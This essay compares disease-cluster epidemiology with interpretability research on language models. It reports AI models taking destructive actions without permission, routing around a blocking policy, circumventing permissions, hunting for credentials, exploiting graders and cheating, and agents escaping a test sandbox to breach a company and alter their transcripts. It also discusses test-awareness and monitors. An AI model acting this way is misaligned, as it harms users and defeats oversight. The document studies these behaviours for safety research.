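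In 1999, Dickinson and Parker used more than 100,000 births in Cumbria, excluding Seascale, to estimate how leukemia risk varied with the share of parents from outside the county. Their model predicted a large excess in Seascale. The actual number of cases was even higher, but chance could explain the difference. Doll concluded that researchers could perhaps regard the hypothesis as established.

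Population mixing remains the best explanation of the cluster, though "established" was probably too strong. The government's advisory committee had doubted in 1996 that mixing could cause so large an excess for so long. "Mixing" can also mean evacuation, commuting or construction, which gives researchers many chances to find a match. Doll expected the infection to be very hard to identify, and almost twenty years later Kendall and colleagues still described a role for infection as a possibility attracting more interest.

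The excess in Seascale continued from 1984 to 1990, after the broadcast, which is good evidence that the original cluster wasn't just chance. There was no excess from 1991 to 2006, and neither period shows which explanation is correct.

### What a second positive test adds

In the earlier calculation, 1 cluster in 100 had a cause that investigators could find. A positive test raised the chance of such a cause to 14%, because 10,000 clusters produced 80 true positives and 495 false positives.

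Suppose investigators test those 575 clusters again, on new data, with a test that has the same 80% power and 5% false positive rate. About 64 of the 80 real causes pass again, but only about 25 of the 495 false ones do:

0.01 × 0.80² / (0.01 × 0.80² + 0.99 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.72

The chance of a real cause rises from 14% to 72%. If the second test is negative, it falls to about 3%.

This assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently. Two studies may share patients, a faulty map of the water supply, or a registry that records one area more thoroughly than another. A false positive caused by such a flaw will tend to appear both times. The next table assumes that it always does, while real causes still have an 80% chance of passing the second test:

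| Share of false positives caused by a shared flaw | False positives after both tests | Chance that a double positive is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 72% |
| 10% | 72 | 47% |
| 25% | 142 | 31% |
| 50% | 260 | 20% |
| All | 495 | 11% |

Even a fairly small overlap removes much of the benefit. In the last row, the second test makes things slightly worse, because it rejects a fifth of the real causes and none of the false ones. So it mattered that Draper and colleagues excluded Gardner's cases, even though they had so many others.

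### Held-out evidence for features

Researchers can hold out at least four kinds of evidence about a feature, which guard against different mistakes:

| Held-out evidence | Test of "destroying evidence" | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | More passages from the same collection | The label fits only the passages that someone read |
| New kinds of text | Recipes, medical notes, other languages | The label fits only that collection |
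| New model versions | The released model instead of a training snapshot | Later training changed what the feature does |
| A different method | A separately trained probe, or a search of the training data | The result depends on the SAE |

Most published tests of labels use new examples. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote a label for a neuron after seeing passages that activated it, then used only the label to guess how active the neuron would be on each word of other passages. The score measured how well the guesses matched the neuron's real activity. In a simpler test, common for SAE features, a model is given the label and a mixture of passages and tries to pick out the ones that activate the feature.

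The choice of passages can matter more than the quality of the label. Here are some invented results for the engineer's feature, with 50 passages in each row:

| New passages | Feature active? | Correct with "destroying evidence" | Correct with "getting rid of things" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activity | Yes | 46 | 49 |
| Chosen at random | No | 50 | 48 |
| Half-strength activity, such as throwing out bread | Yes | 5 | 47 |
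| Near misses, such as police collecting evidence | No | 40 | 49 |

Testing on only the first two rows gives scores of 96% and 97%, so the labels look equally good. Testing on all four rows gives 71% and 97%. All 200 passages are new, but only the last two rows contain the cases that distinguish the explanations.

### When the text changes

A feature's label can fit thousands of new passages and still reflect the collection they came from rather than the feature's general behavior. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT, using several collections of text, including Wikipedia and books. A neuron often seemed to represent one clear concept in one collection and a different concept in another.

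Part of the reason is that each collection contains only a narrow range of the sentences people might write. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the few sentences that score highest in almost any direction probably have something in common. A reader can easily mistake their shared subject for the neuron's meaning. This result about BERT predates SAEs for language models, but the engineer's label came from the same sort of evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such cases interpretability illusions, meaning explanations that look valid but don't reflect the model's computation.

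*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar text when SAEs were used to detect harmful requests. A probe that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples well. A probe with about 20 features did well on new prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse on prompts from other sources. An ordinary probe trained on the model's raw activations was nearly perfect on both. Retraining the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap.

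These results don't show that the features were mislabeled, and one detection task can't settle whether SAEs are useful. But a team that had tested only on familiar prompts would have thought the 20-feature probe worked.

### Checking a description that may be invented

Activation verbalizers are harder to test than labels because they produce a new description for each activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so there is no known answer to check a description against.

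A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment with two verbalizers for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. A verbalizer normally starts by learning from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, but for one of these, the researchers asked Claude to make false statements instead. After training, the normal pair of models captured 70% of the variance in the activations, and the pair that began with falsehoods captured 68%.

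The researchers then checked the descriptions on 1,000 new texts. Claude judged 7.6% of the normal verbalizer's claims to be true, against 0.7% for the other, although the two had almost the same reconstruction score. Both figures are low, but the model and training set were small. Anthropic's verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less well than either of the small ones, but its claims were true much more often. It was right on 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details.

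In the same experiments, the researchers also added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, and training removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps. Training seems good at removing irrelevant claims, but not at replacing false claims that still carry information about the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time from a description and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. They could also check claims about a passage by reading the passage, but that doesn't show whether a verbalizer correctly describes the model's thinking.

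For that, they changed the circumstances and checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts, and counted a transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. They made three comparisons:

- **Tests and real use.** More than 5% of transcripts were test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested in writing. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts were test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
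- **More realistic tests.** The researchers rewrote the prompts in 11 evaluations. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences could be noise.
- **Steering.** Adding a direction for test awareness raised measured awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered it.

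The first comparison also included real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around safeguards. Measured awareness was low in these conversations too. They provide some of the data on dramatic situations in real use that the earlier Mythos Preview comparison lacked, though for a different model.

The rewritten prompts are probably the best of the three tests, because they keep the task the same and change how artificial it looks. Steering is the weakest, because it tests whether the verbalizer can read a test-awareness signal added to the activations. That is less informative about how well the verbalizer describes unsteered activations.

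In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the verbalizer also missed some of the model's awareness of being tested. The model wrote about being tested more often than the verbalizer detected that awareness, apparently because 50 tokens were a small sample of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare situations, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

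The researchers also checked some individual explanations with other methods. For example, Opus 4.6 had to calculate a sum, whose answer was 491, using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. In an attribution graph, which estimates how much different features contribute to an output, a feature for "ends in 91" also outweighed the one for the tool's result. The two methods could still share some errors, but agreement between them is better evidence than another description from the same verbalizer.

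The nearest thing to a test with a known answer used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. AI agents equipped with a verbalizer could identify this cause without access to the training data, even though the verbalizer's own training text didn't include the documents. But verbalizers trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual flaws and not of the general idea behind them, so a negative result may come from looking at the wrong layer.

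### Cheap data and its traps

Researchers in Ontario needed 39 years of records to find 112 children with leukemia, of whom six had fathers with a recorded dose. An engineer can produce 400 new cleanup tasks in a morning, make more if those aren't enough, and choose cases that would distinguish between two explanations. Epidemiologists have no equivalent, and this is probably the biggest advantage that interpretability researchers have over them.

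But 400 prompts may contain much less than 400 prompts' worth of evidence. Suppose a colleague writes 20 templates and asks a language model for 20 variations of each, changing only the names and file types. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction for clustered samples divides the sample size by

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5

so the 400 prompts are worth about 38 independent ones. Checking for identical wording won't catch this problem. It's better to write tasks from many different starting points, keep all variations of a template on the same side of the split between exploration and testing, and count templates as well as prompts.

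Held-out data are no longer independent once they have been used to revise an explanation. Suppose an engineer tests the label "destroying evidence" on 400 tasks, reads the failures and changes the label to "hiding mistakes". The same tasks can't confirm the new label because they helped suggest it, which makes them index cases. The engineer can write another 400 tasks, which is much easier than waiting for another generation of children, as investigators of a childhood disease cluster may have to do.

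The model may change between analysis and release. Developers often study training snapshots, and further training can alter a feature's role or the behavior it was supposed to explain. Anthropic usually trains its verbalizers on early versions of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these verbalizers seem to work well on later versions, but say they didn't study this carefully.

The same model can behave differently in another setting. In one experiment, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a hidden instruction saying that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number. The result depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Their explanation of why the model chose even numbers may still be correct, but it doesn't describe what customers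 would see.

This is why the engineer's plan specifies the released model. If turning the feature down makes a training snapshot more open about its deletions but has no effect on the released model, the team has explained a model that nobody will use.

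## Showing that an association is a cause

An explanation can pass a test on new data and still be wrong about the cause. For example, Draper and colleagues' large study found extra leukemia among radiation workers' children, but the radiation probably wasn't the reason.

To explain a cluster, investigators have to support three separate claims:

| Claim | Disease cluster | Model behavior |
|---|---|---|
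| The excess is real | There are more cases than expected | The model takes the action more often than it should |
| It goes with an exposure | Exposed people have the disease more often | The feature is more active before the action |
| The exposure causes it | Without the exposure, some of the patients would have stayed well | Changing the feature, and nothing else, changes how often the model takes the action |

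Most investigations stop at the first or second claim. Woburn had a real excess of leukemia, but its association with the wells was uncertain. In three famous clusters, however, investigators reached the third claim, that the association was causal.

### DES and vaginal cancer

In the 1971 study of diethylstilbestrol (DES), the mothers of seven of the eight patients had taken the drug, compared with none of the 32 comparison mothers. The patients were 15 to 22 years old, and Arthur Herbst, the study's lead author, recalls in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* that nobody on the team had heard of their type of tumor in young people. The disease was so rare that nobody had to calculate an expected count to see that eight patients at one hospital were too many.

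According to the epidemiologist Clapp, the idea came from a patient who told a doctor that her mother had taken DES. The doctors then asked the other patients. She is therefore an index case for the explanation, and her history can't help to test it. Six of the other seven patients had mothers who had taken the drug. If those six mothers had been scattered at random among the remaining 39, the chance that all six would be patients' mothers is about 1 in 466,000. This is less extreme than the 1 in 2.3 million for the full group, but it needs much less correction for other exposures, because the doctors already suspected DES when they asked.

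The third claim was harder. Doctors prescribed DES to prevent miscarriages, so the women who took it tended to have had trouble with pregnancy already. *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer, 1971) reported that history too:

| Mother's history | Patients | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Had lost an earlier pregnancy | 6 of 8 | 5 of 32 |
| Bled during this pregnancy | 3 of 8 | 1 of 32 |

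Chance alone would produce a difference in earlier pregnancy losses at least this large, in this direction, only about 1 time in 390. So perhaps whatever caused the miscarriages also caused the cancer, and taking DES was only a sign that a woman had that problem. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, and 40 mothers are too few to rule it out.

Data from more patients supported the second claim. Herbst (1972) obtained pregnancy histories for 66 patients' mothers. Of these, 49 had taken DES or a related drug, nine had taken an unidentified drug because of bleeding or an earlier loss, and eight had taken no such drug. Even if one pregnancy in ten had involved DES or a related drug, and none of the nine unidentified drugs was one of these, the odds ratio would be about 26. The eight unexposed mothers also show that DES isn't the only cause of the disease.

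An earlier experiment helped support the third claim. In the early 1950s, doctors at the University of Chicago gave either DES or a placebo to about 1,600 pregnant women and found that DES didn't prevent miscarriage. Two decades later, researchers examined the daughters and found adenosis, misplaced glandular tissue in the vagina, far more often in the DES group. Herbst had reported this tissue alongside many of the cancers. The mothers' medical problems couldn't explain the difference, because both groups had them. The trial was too small to show an effect on the cancer itself, which develops in only about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters.

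### Liver cancer at a plastics plant

Between 1967 and 1973, four men who made polyvinyl chloride at a B.F. Goodrich plant in Louisville, Kentucky, developed angiosarcoma of the liver. The United States had about 25 cases a year. At that rate, a workforce of 1,000 would have about one case every 8,000 years.

Even if the normal rate for middle-aged men were ten times the average, the chance of four or more cases in seven years would still be about 1 in 5 billion. An unrecorded search undermines most cluster reports, because someone could have noticed a cluster of any rare tumor at any factory. That search hardly matters here, since even a million combinations of tumor and factory would raise the chance of a coincidence like this only to about 1 in 5,000.

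The men had worked for years with vinyl chloride, the gas from which the plastic is made, but they had also shared a building and exposure to the same other chemicals. Before anyone connected the Louisville cases, the Italian researcher Cesare Maltoni had found the same rare tumor in rats he exposed to the gas. Doctors later found more patients at other plants that made the plastic. US regulators cut the legal limit for the gas in workplace air from 500 parts per million to 1, and the tumor has almost disappeared among workers hired since.

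### Kaposi's sarcoma and two viruses

In July 1981, the CDC reported 26 cases of Kaposi's sarcoma among gay men in New York and California. The cancer had been rare in the United States and had mostly affected older men. Many of the new patients had used inhaled nitrites, a recreational drug, and some researchers first suspected the drug. But patients differed most from healthy gay men in their number of sexual partners. People with hemophilia and transfusion recipients then developed the same immune failure, which pointed to an infection that blood could carry. Researchers identified HIV in 1983 and 1984.

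HIV was only part of the explanation. In 1990, Valerie Beral and colleagues reported that 21% of gay and bisexual men with AIDS had Kaposi's sarcoma, compared with 1% of men with AIDS and hemophilia, most of whom had caught HIV from blood products. If HIV alone caused the tumor, the route of infection shouldn't matter so much. Beral's group suggested that a second, sexually transmitted infection was also involved. In 1994, Yuan Chang, Patrick Moore and colleagues found a previously unknown herpesvirus in the tumors. The herpesvirus starts the cancer, and HIV makes it far more likely by damaging the immune system.

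Drugs that suppress HIV have made Kaposi's sarcoma much less common. This is evidence that HIV is a cause of the cancer, which is correct, but it doesn't show how HIV causes it. Someone who knew only about the drugs' effect would probably conclude, wrongly, that HIV turns cells cancerous.

### Why these clusters were different

All three diseases were so rare among the kinds of people who got them that a few cases were enough to establish an excess. The increases in risk were also enormous. In 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed why a large increase helps with the third claim. If a hidden factor fully explains a ninefold risk, it must be at least nine times as common among exposed people as among everyone else. Many things could be twice as common among people who live near a factory, but it's hard to think of anything hundreds of times as common among men who make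 one kind of plastic, apart from the materials they work with.

The groups were also well defined. An employer knows who worked in a building, and a mother or her doctor can often say what she took. But nobody at Woburn could say how much water from the two contaminated wells each child had drunk.

In 1965, Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before calling an association a cause. Three were the most useful in these cases. The strength of the association made coincidence and confounding unlikely, its consistency across hospitals and factories made a local error unlikely, and experiments showed what happened when someone changed the exposure. Plausibility, also on the list, gave little support to the case against DES, since doctors then knew of no drug that caused cancer in people exposed before birth.

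### Calm and destructive actions

Interpretability researchers can run their own experiments, so they should establish the third claim much more often. For example, Anthropic found that steering an early version of Claude Mythos Preview toward calm made it more destructive.

The researchers started with real internal sessions of Claude Code in which the model had done something hard to reverse, such as deleting files or changing a live database, without permission or against an instruction. They cut each transcript just before the action and had the model continue from there many times. The equivalent experiment in epidemiology would be to return the same patient to the day before the illness repeatedly, with and without the exposure.

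They then steered with a large panel of candidates, chosen because their labels seemed relevant. The panel included SAE features, emotion directions and persona directions. (A persona direction comes from contrasting the activity of models prompted to have different personalities.) Three groups reliably changed what the model did:

| Steering toward | Written deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
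| Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

The third group is roughly what anyone would expect, which makes it a useful check on the method. If steering toward caution had made the model reckless, the result for calm would have been hard to trust.

Anthropic plots each effect as the rate when adding a direction minus the rate when subtracting it. This difference can show that the direction matters, but not whether adding it or subtracting it changed the rate. Suppose the normal rate of destructive actions was 30%. Rates of 45% with added calm and 30% with subtracted calm would give a difference of 15 points, and so would rates of 30% and 15%. In the first case, adding calm makes the model more destructive, while in the second, the model is already about as destructive as calm can make it.

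The researchers also looked for the same pattern without steering. In otherwise similar transcripts, they compared the steps before a destructive action with the steps before a harmless pause for thought. Positive emotion was higher before the destructive actions, while negative emotion and the rigorous personas were lower. This agrees with the steering results and suggests that the directions also vary in the relevant way without intervention.

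The comparison group is a problem, however, because one set of steps leads to a destructive action and the other to a harmless pause. The comparison therefore can't show whether positive emotion goes with destruction or with acting without pausing. A third set, the steps before harmless actions that the model took without pausing, would help to separate the two. If positive emotion is just as high there, it goes with acting quickly in general, and destruction is what acting quickly led to in these transcripts.

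### What the steering established

Anthropic's tentative explanation, the comparison with human rumination, contains several claims, and the evidence for them varies a lot:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Adding or subtracting these directions changes the rate of destructive actions in these transcripts | Strong, from the steering |
| The change happens because the model deliberates more or less | Fairly good, because deliberation moved the right way and generally made destructive actions less likely |
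| The same thing happens without steering | Moderate, from the comparison of unsteered transcripts |
| The directions work because they represent emotions | Weak, because they could have carried something else from the stories |
| The process resembles human rumination | An analogy |

The second claim would be easy to strengthen. Suppose the model takes the destructive action in 10% of runs after deliberating and in 50% without deliberating. If it normally deliberates in half of runs, the overall rate is 30%. If calm cuts deliberation to a quarter of runs and does nothing else, the rate should rise to 40%. A rise to 55% would mean calm also works in some other way. Researchers could also add calm and force the model to deliberate every time. If the extra destructive actions vanish, the drop in deliberation probably explains them.

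Analogy is also on Hill's list. Hill thought that after thalidomide and rubella, doctors should accept slighter evidence that another drug or virus had harmed a fetus. Thalidomide and rubella were established causes of harm in the same species by a similar route. An analogy with human rumination doesn't support a claim about a language model as strongly, but it is a reasonable source of hypotheses, which is roughly how Anthropic uses it.

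Even if every row of the table were true, the table wouldn't explain why the model learned to behave this way. Anthropic compared the final model with its pretrained version, which had been trained on a large amount of text but not yet as an assistant. On the same transcripts, the emotion directions were about equally active in both versions, while the rigorous personas were more active in the final model. These results are consistent with the model having learned to deliberate more, and they don't suggest that later training made it dangerously calm.

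The same comparison showed that cheating on tasks and excessive initiative had increased most during later training, while destructive actions had fallen slightly. Anthropic struggled to trace such changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behavior often changed as training went on. Searching the training data for phrases or commands from the bad behavior was much simpler and sometimes worked, turning up examples that had directly rewarded it. The Charleston investigators similarly found the explanation for their cluster in occupational records rather than in anything about the neighborhood.

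### A feature that works both ways

A single steering test can be misleading. For example, in an episode where the model searched for credentials it hadn't been given, turning the "unsafe and risky code" feature either up or down reduced the search. Anthropic measured this at a range of strengths, and the model began refusing well before the steering was strong enough to damage the text.

In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behavior *more* common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. A researcher who ran just one test could therefore reach any of these conclusions:

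| Only test | Tempting conclusion |
|---|---|
| Turn the feature down | It drives the bad behavior |
| Turn it up moderately, in one of the other settings | It drives the bad behavior |
| Turn it up a lot | It prevents the bad behavior |

Anthropic thinks the feature carries both the idea of the risky action and a sense that the action is bad, so that increasing it a little makes the idea more prominent and increasing it a lot triggers refusal. This explanation fits the curve, but Anthropic proposed it after seeing the curve, so it needs a new test. Researchers could predict that other features for forbidden actions will show the same rise and fall, and that features for harmless actions won't.

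The other evidence for the dual role is that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and agitated, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. Those three each had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for less than 2% of its squared length. That is still much higher than the similarity expected between two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. But the directions for hatred, disgust and rage probably resemble one another, so the ten matches are much weaker evidence than ten independent matches would be.

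This feature is hard to use as an alarm because a high reading could mean that the model is about to do something dangerous or that it's about to refuse. The feature was active while the unsteered model went ahead with its search, but more of the same activity would have stopped the search.

### How an intervention can mislead

Steering is an experiment, and experiments are usually the best evidence of causation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that experiments on neural networks can still fail to show causation, largely because a network can produce the same result in many ways.

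One problem is that redundancy can hide a cause. If either of two pathways can produce a behavior, turning off just one changes nothing because the other still works. Each test suggests that the pathway it turned off doesn't matter, though turning off both would stop the behavior. Researchers have seen other parts of a network compensate for a part they removed, which they call the hydra effect. A negative steering result is therefore weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant. Kaposi's sarcoma in AIDS patients is roughly the reverse, because it takes both immune damage and the herpesvirus. Preventing either one prevents most of the cancers, so each can look like the whole cause.

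Steering can also push a model into a state that it never reaches on its own. Anthropic added its directions at every token and sometimes at several layers, whereas a natural signal might appear only briefly at one layer. Epidemiologists have the same worry about animal studies that use huge doses. Maltoni's rat experiments were persuasive partly because factory workers had also breathed very high concentrations. Readable output doesn't rule out the problem, because a model could still write coherently in an unnatural state. It would help to measure how strongly the direction is normally active and report how the steered values compare with that range. If the natural values run from 0 to 3 and the steering adds 10, the experiment shows what the direction can do at an unusual strength, which may differ from what it normally does.

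A third problem affects a related method called patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's activity from one run into another. They often copy only the activity along a chosen direction. If the output changes, they may wrongly conclude that the model uses that direction.

A tiny example shows how. Suppose the activity has two components, a and b. In normal runs, a is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for the other, but nothing later in the network uses it. The other component, b, can change the output, but it's always 0 because the model really produces the behavior somewhere else. Now a researcher picks the diagonal direction, which mixes a and b equally, and patches it from a run at (1, 0) into a run at (−1, 0). The two runs differ along the diagonal by √2, so the patch adds √2 times the unit vector (1, 1)/√2, which is (1, 1):

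(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Now b is 1, and the output changes. Although a tracks the input and b controls the output, the model never connects them. The patch changed the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which makes it look as if the researcher has found a direction that does both.

The emotion directions could have a milder version of this problem. They came from stories about characters who felt a certain way, and such stories differ in more than mood. A paranoid character thinks about what might go wrong much more than a relaxed one does. The "paranoia" direction may therefore partly represent thinking about what might go wrong, and that part alone could make the model more careful.

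### When several explanations fit

There are at least three explanations for the emotion result. Anthropic's depends on whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. Another depends on how alert or agitated the emotion is, since peaceful and relaxed are drowsy emotions, while frustration and paranoia are tense. A third depends on what the characters in the stories were thinking about. All three predict the steering results, the change in deliberation and the pattern in the unsteered transcripts.

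This is the problem of non-identifiability, and more data of the same kind won't fix it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the idea precise. Researchers choose a set of questions about the model, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure of error, D. The score of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the model's real answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

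The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest score, ignoring differences that don't matter. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them. It also notes that when at least one explanation fits perfectly, dropping a question can't break any ties and may create more.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't always leave a single candidate either. Exhaustive searches of very small networks have found many incompatible circuits that all reproduced the behavior and contained no unnecessary parts. A team that stops looking after finding one such circuit will think it has found the explanation.

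The remedy is to ask questions on which the explanations disagree. For the emotion result, these would do:

| New test | If pleasantness matters | If agitation matters | If story content matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer toward excitement | More destructive actions | Fewer | Depends on whether the excited characters stop to think |
| Steer toward gloom | Fewer | More | Depends on whether the gloomy characters weigh risks |
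| Steer toward calm, using stories in which calm characters weigh risks carefully | More | More | Fewer |

Another episode offers weak evidence about the first row. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way around its permissions, and the verbalizer's descriptions suggested rising excitement as the model worked out the plan. That fits pleasantness better than agitation, but it's only one transcript, and the verbalizer's descriptions are sometimes made up.

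These tests could also show that all three explanations are partly right. The model may mix mood, alertness and attention to risk much as the text it learned from does. In that case, the best description might be less interesting than "calm makes the model destructive" but more useful for preventing the behavior.

### Later models

Several later system cards contain new experiments on the inside of a model, but not a repeat of this one. They include the cards for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Opus 5 in July, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Destructive actions have become rarer in some models, which leaves fewer cases to study. Anthropic reported a substantial reduction between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, for example. But it found Mythos 5 more prone to such actions than some other recent models, so there were still enough cases to study.

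The Mythos 5 card includes a better-designed steering experiment on a different question. During training, the model sometimes seemed to think about how a grader would score its work. To test whether this affected its behavior, the researchers built three directions for grader awareness and steered against each. They kept the steering weak enough to leave the quality of the output almost unchanged. As a control, they built a fourth direction from two sentences unrelated to grading, one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving.

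Steering the model against grader awareness made it less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or announce that it was following instructions. Its training reward also fell, most of all when the steering used the direction most specific to exploiting a grader. These results fit the researchers' earlier suspicion that graders were rewarding these habits.

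Then they tried a different intervention. They rewrote the training prompts to look more like real use, and the three habits became less common again. But grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the prompts must have contributed. With the steering result alone, it would have been tempting to call grader awareness the explanation. With both, Anthropic concluded that it was one influence among several. (These tests used a version of the model that differed from the final one in important ways.)

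Later cards also suggest other explanations for destructive actions. In one episode, Opus 5 tried to delete rows from a live database, and a policy blocked the attempt. The model considered asking the user to run the deletion, then used a workaround without asking. Anthropic reports that verbalizer descriptions from just before the action suggested that the model believed the user had already approved, though the transcript contains no approval. Anthropic found the same pattern in an early version of Mythos 5.1. A false belief about permission is a different cause from a good mood and would need a different fix. So far the evidence is only observational. Researchers could test this explanation by steering against the representation of approval and checking whether the model stops to ask.

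The Mythos 5.1 card describes another pattern that bears on the rumination story. The model sometimes reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action when the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that it had already decided. If that is right, deliberation didn't protect anyone in those cases, and making the model deliberate more might only produce longer justifications. The transcripts came from a different model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they can't show how often this happens. They are still a good reason to run the forced deliberation test before anyone relies on deliberation as a safeguard.

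## How much evidence each safety decision needs

A developer should require stronger evidence to rely on deliberation as a safeguard than to pause a model over a suspected problem. The developer loses some time if the suspicion is wrong, but people may discover that a safeguard doesn't work only after the model has done harm.

Suppose a pause costs 1 unit, a missed danger costs 50, and a pause always prevents the harm. Pausing then costs 1 whatever happens, while carrying on costs 50p on average, where p is the probability of danger. Pausing is worthwhile if

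50p > 1, or p > 2%

If a pause prevents only half of the harm, the threshold rises to 4%. These figures are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but most plausible values give a threshold well below 50%.

In the earlier calculation, a positive test raised the chance of a real cause from 1% to 14%. That is a poor basis for announcing a cause, but it is seven times the 2% needed for a pause. Starting from 1%, evidence slightly more than twice as likely when there is a danger as when there isn't would justify a pause.

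If there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, lowering that chance to below 2% takes evidence that is about 5.5 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is dangerous.

### Where developers use explanations

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first to include interpretability tests. By December 2026, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey reports that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The team also uses them to investigate why models have misbehaved.

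One reason to use them now is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its own tests.

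Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its own turn toward practical safety problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. At OpenAI, the persona features that Wang and colleagues found are the nearest equivalent to Anthropic's investigations. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. This interest doesn't show that OpenAI bases decisions on such work.

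Explanations of a model's internals have at least four uses, and a wrong explanation does different damage in each:

| Use | Example | Cost of a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an alarm | A monitor flags an agent's session | People stop or check harmless work, and may start to ignore alarms |
| Explaining an incident | Investigators say why a model attacked a real company | The developer fixes the wrong thing and the incident happens again |
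| Changing training | The developer removes tasks that seem to reward bad behavior | The effort is wasted, or the behavior continues in a form that is harder to see |
| Reassuring people | The developer says a model behaves well even when it doesn't suspect a test | The developer releases a dangerous model |

### Alarms can be wrong most of the time

An alarm only has to show people where to look. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that triggers automatic safeguards or human review. A reviewer can dismiss a mistaken alarm without learning what caused it.

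But false alarms add up. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of them dangerous. A monitor that catches 80% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 10,000 alarms a day, of which only 8 (0.08%) are real. If missing a dangerous session is 50 times as bad as stopping a session, stopping every flagged session isn't worthwhile.

A quick check by another model might take only 0.01 units, which lowers the threshold to 0.01/50, or 0.02%. Every alarm passes that threshold, so the developer should check them all and stop only the sessions that still look bad. The developer could justify stopping sessions without a check only if the monitor's false positive rate were about 0.04% or lower.

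Having no alarm can be much worse. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the monitor it now uses, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

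OpenAI's monitor reads what the agents write, which can be false. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the breach and found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all in small ways. It couldn't rule out having missed more skillful alterations. According to Henry, the words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's 91-page report, and the investigators couldn't run the main model involved.

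A monitor that reads activations doesn't depend on the model's own account of its reasoning, so it may catch some dangers that a monitor of written reasoning would miss. A verbalizer can produce false descriptions of activations, but the monitor can still be a useful extra alarm even if nobody would accept its output as an explanation.

### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of a simulation.

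If that explanation had been right, cutting the exercises off from the internet would have solved most of the problem. Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness.

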